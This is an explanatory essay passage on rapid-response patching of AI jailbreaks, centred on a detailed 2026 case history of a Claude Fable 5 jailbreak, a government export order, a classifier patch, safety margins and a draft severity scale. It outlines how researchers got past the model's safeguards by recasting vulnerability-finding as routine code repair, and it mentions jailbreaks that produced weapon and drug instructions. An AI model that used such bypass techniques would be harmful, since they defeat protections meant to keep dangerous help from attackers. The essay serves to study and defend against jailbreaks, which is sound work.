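Peng and colleagues argue that a weakness does little damage if the developer fixes it before many people exploit it. The developer therefore has to hear about new jailbreaks early. Cash bounties help, and so does monitoring, especially if most people who find jailbreaks mean no harm and use the same techniques as attackers. Attackers might also give themselves away by trying a jailbreak on something mild, such as a swear word, before asking for anything dangerous. The developer then has to update its system quickly, with a patch that also covers variants.

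The argument for rapid response is strongest for harms that grow with use. Someone who writes scam messages with a jailbroken chatbot needs the jailbreak to keep working, so patching it after 20 hours instead of 90 prevents most of the damage. Peng and colleagues conceded that rapid response alone may not be enough when a single answer could cause substantial harm.

Faster patching still reduces that risk, but the remaining risk adds up over many jailbreaks. As an invented example, suppose someone capable of grave harm tries the latest jailbreak once every 1,000 hours on average, and 15 new jailbreaks appear in a row. If each works for 90 hours, the chance that such a person finds one working is 1 − e^(−1.35), or about 74%. If each works for 20 hours, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%.

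A developer can lower the figure further by patching faster, but a patch that depends on seeing a successful attack cannot stop the first one. That requires a safeguard that already covers the new technique.

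## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak and its patch, June to December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safety classifiers meant to block its use in cyberattacks. Three days later, the US government restricted the model because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic switched it off for all users. Anthropic restored it on July 1 with a patch. Companies, officials and outside experts argued in public about how serious the jailbreak was, so this cycle of jailbreak and patch is easier to follow than most.

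### The release and the first claim of a jailbreak

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone but gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. When Fable 5's classifiers flag dangerous work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

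Testers had broken some of the safeguards before the release, according to Anthropic documentation cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, an American security think tank. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days had extended it to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, but that someone probably would eventually. It aimed to leave only narrow jailbreaks easy to develop and to catch broader ones by monitoring, for which it kept customers' data for 30 days.

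Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general public information. It said he had talked the model out of its own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers.

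Both accounts could be true. A user who gets past the model's refusal training has found a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, but the classifiers may still block the most dangerous answers. Screenshots of mild answers can't show whether the classifiers would have blocked more dangerous ones. Schneier (2026) nevertheless concluded in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks had been "bypassed within days".

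### The Amazon report and the export order

Amazon researchers made the second claim. According to GeekWire, Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more.

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who said she was not paid for her opinion. According to her description, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers used code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed when they asked for an ordinary repair. They then did further work by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs.

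Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11, and that at least five other companies did the same that night or the next morning. On June 12, according to Fortune (2026), the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Even Sangfor's automated system needs at least 16 hours to produce and test a patch, so Anthropic could have met the deadline only with a crude block or by withdrawing the models.

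The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to the company said the call with the deadline came at 1 p.m. and gave no details of the threat.

The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison, who had a program querying Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. According to CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

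### How serious was the jailbreak?

According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a national security threat, because none was more capable than Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the report as an isolated finding when it could have fixed the problem or paused access.

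Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that the company does not share the details.

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

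Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but two outside experts broadly agreed with it. GeekWire reported that Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, said Fable 5 had found bugs in at least four programs but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information". Moussouris went further, arguing that the researchers had not bypassed a safeguard at all and that finding, fixing and testing bugs is what defenders need from an AI model.

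Because the Amazon researchers used known and planted vulnerabilities, their test was unlikely to reveal an ability that only Fable 5 had. Anthropic's comparison shows that other models could do what was in the report, but not whether the same technique would have worked on code with flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find. The government's worry makes more sense if it would have worked, and Anthropic's position does if the classifiers would have stopped it.

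Many critics of the order also objected to the procedure. More than 100 security researchers said the ban was hampering defensive work, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Senator Mark Warner, who favours closer scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that such restrictions need a transparent process with clear rules. Anthropic also supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company.

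### What the patch did

On June 26, the Commerce Department let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, it withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that a product ends up with people who should not have it. According to Cyber Security News, the letter to Anthropic attributed the decision to the company's promises to look for and report security risks, work with the government on future releases, and disclose malicious use of the two models.

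Lifting the controls was therefore not an official verdict on the patch's strength. The closest to one is Anthropic's report that researchers at the department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gave no figures from those tests.

The patch was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might answer, but without enough detail to help an attacker.

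This figure applies to the known technique. If Anthropic tested that technique on code the Amazon researchers had not used, the result covers new texts, the third of the four levels of change. It does not measure how well the patch blocks a different way of making security work look like routine programming. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, even the best patch worked less well on altered attacks than on familiar ones, and the same may be true of Anthropic's.

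The fallback to Opus 4.8 also limited what the patch could achieve. When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had named among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. The red-team study of the two models also found that Opus 4.8 is easier to jailbreak. The patch therefore did little to stop anyone from finding the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Its value was in stopping people from using the technique to access Fable 5 capabilities that Opus 4.8 lacked.

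Anthropic said that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as one would expect from a patch against a request to repair code. Moussouris had predicted this kind of problem, arguing that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. After Fable 5 returned, many users thought it had become less intelligent. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post on the later models, paddo (2026) wrote that an outside benchmark showed that the model was the same but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

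In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave the safeguards a qualified defence. He found them overeager and was annoyed that he could not ask Fable 5 about its own documentation. But he thought the realistic alternative was no Fable 5 at all, and that a user who gets Opus 4.8 for 5% of requests is better off than one who gets it for all of them. He wanted Anthropic to cut that rate to 1% and then to 0.1%.

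### The safety margin

Many of the false positives were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a range of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and only requests above 80 could do real harm. A jailbreak lowers every score by 15 points. If the classifier blocks everything above 75, the jailbreak lets through requests with a true score of up to 90, some of them harmful. Lowering the threshold to 50 means that the same jailbreak lets through only requests with a true score of up to 65, which are all harmless. An attacker would then need a jailbreak that lowers scores by more than 30 points, but the classifier would also block harmless requests that score between 50 and 80.

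In July, Anthropic published a list sorting cybersecurity tasks into categories. The classifiers should block malware, sabotage and data theft outright. They should also block hacking and exploit development, even though security professionals do this work, until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find counts as low-risk, but the classifiers still block much of it as a safety margin. Anthropic placed the Amazon jailbreak in this low-risk category.

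A patch can fail without much harm when the margin is wide. If someone alters the Amazon technique so that it works again but still produces only routine repairs, an attacker gains about what Opus 4.8 already offers. Patch transfer then matters mainly for jailbreaks that reach beyond the margin. The company may also learn of a weakness while it exposes only harmless material.

The margin also creates jailbreaks. Because Fable 5 was set to refuse some harmless security work, getting it to do that work counted as bypassing a safeguard, and a report of this was enough to get the model taken down.

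The protection works only if jailbreaks are limited in strength. A request written in a code the classifier cannot read might look harmless however dangerous it is, and no margin would be wide enough to catch it. The worst case would be a universal jailbreak that worked this way. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that every jailbreak reported so far was minor.

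### A scale for severity

The June dispute might have been shorter if the government and Anthropic had agreed on how to rate a jailbreak. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that it was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The sum of four scores determines a jailbreak's level.

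| Criterion | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Gives expert-level help that could have severe consequences | Gives nothing beyond existing tools and models |
| Breadth | Works for many kinds of attack | Works for a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes little effort or skill with chatbots to turn into an attack | Takes skilled prompting and many retries |
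| Discoverability | Is already public | Takes months of specialist work to find, or is known only to a trusted reporter |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other three scores. Anthropic says weaker models could do what the Amazon jailbreak made possible, so it presumably belongs at CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, which Anthropic rated CJS-4.

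The baseline changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been severe, but today the same behaviour would score zero because every scanner detects it. An unpatched jailbreak can therefore become less severe as other tools gain the same ability. This is reasonable for a single product, but it also means a company's jailbreaks can be rated less severe because its competitors' safeguards are weak.

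Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability that would take a long time to patch. This criterion is the part of the scale closest to patch transfer. If Moussouris is right that nobody can separate repairing code from finding its flaws, a jailbreak based on repair requests could qualify, provided it gave attackers something new.

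CNAS had proposed its own four criteria a week earlier. Three resemble Anthropic's, but the fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works in one exchange, in a long conversation or throughout an agent's work. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to handle reports and reproduce each attack and its variants. Repeating those attacks after a patch would supply the figure missing from Anthropic's 99%.

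Anthropic also promised to act faster. It said it would start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity, and that it was setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It invited researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

### Later models

Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 on September 1. It widened the safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks, according to its *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. The safeguards nevertheless produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than those of Anthropic's less restricted Opus 5.

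Anthropic also allowed the new model to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. Two months earlier, it had patched a jailbreak that people had used mostly for this. The change supports the view that the behaviour was never very dangerous, and a variant of the Amazon technique would now unlock little apart from exploits.

Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the top level of the company's own scale, so this does not rule out a jailbreak rated "high", the next level down. paddo noted that every successful break in the system card's attack evaluations had happened on the fallback model. The safeguards also lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by about five percentage points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

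In November, Fable 5.2 kept strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organizations with a legitimate need can apply for the less restricted Mythos through expanded verification programs. Verifying users can reduce false positives for professionals without weakening the classifiers for everyone else.

A December report suggests that at least one of Anthropic's patches may not have worked at all. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item based on an IEEE Spectrum article, reports that a security researcher and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described seven jailbreaks in July. Two worked on Claude. The researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market launch, the researcher retried one and found that exactly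 the same prompts still worked. Anthropic had not answered the researcher's messages about it.

If this is accurate, the patch failed at the first level of change, where even the string blocking of 2023 had worked. But it is one person's account, and iGuRu.gr does not name the Claude model. Anthropic may have patched one model and released another without the fix. The seven jailbreaks produced instructions for petrol bombs and illegal drugs, among other things, and Anthropic's strongest classifiers may not cover some of these subjects.
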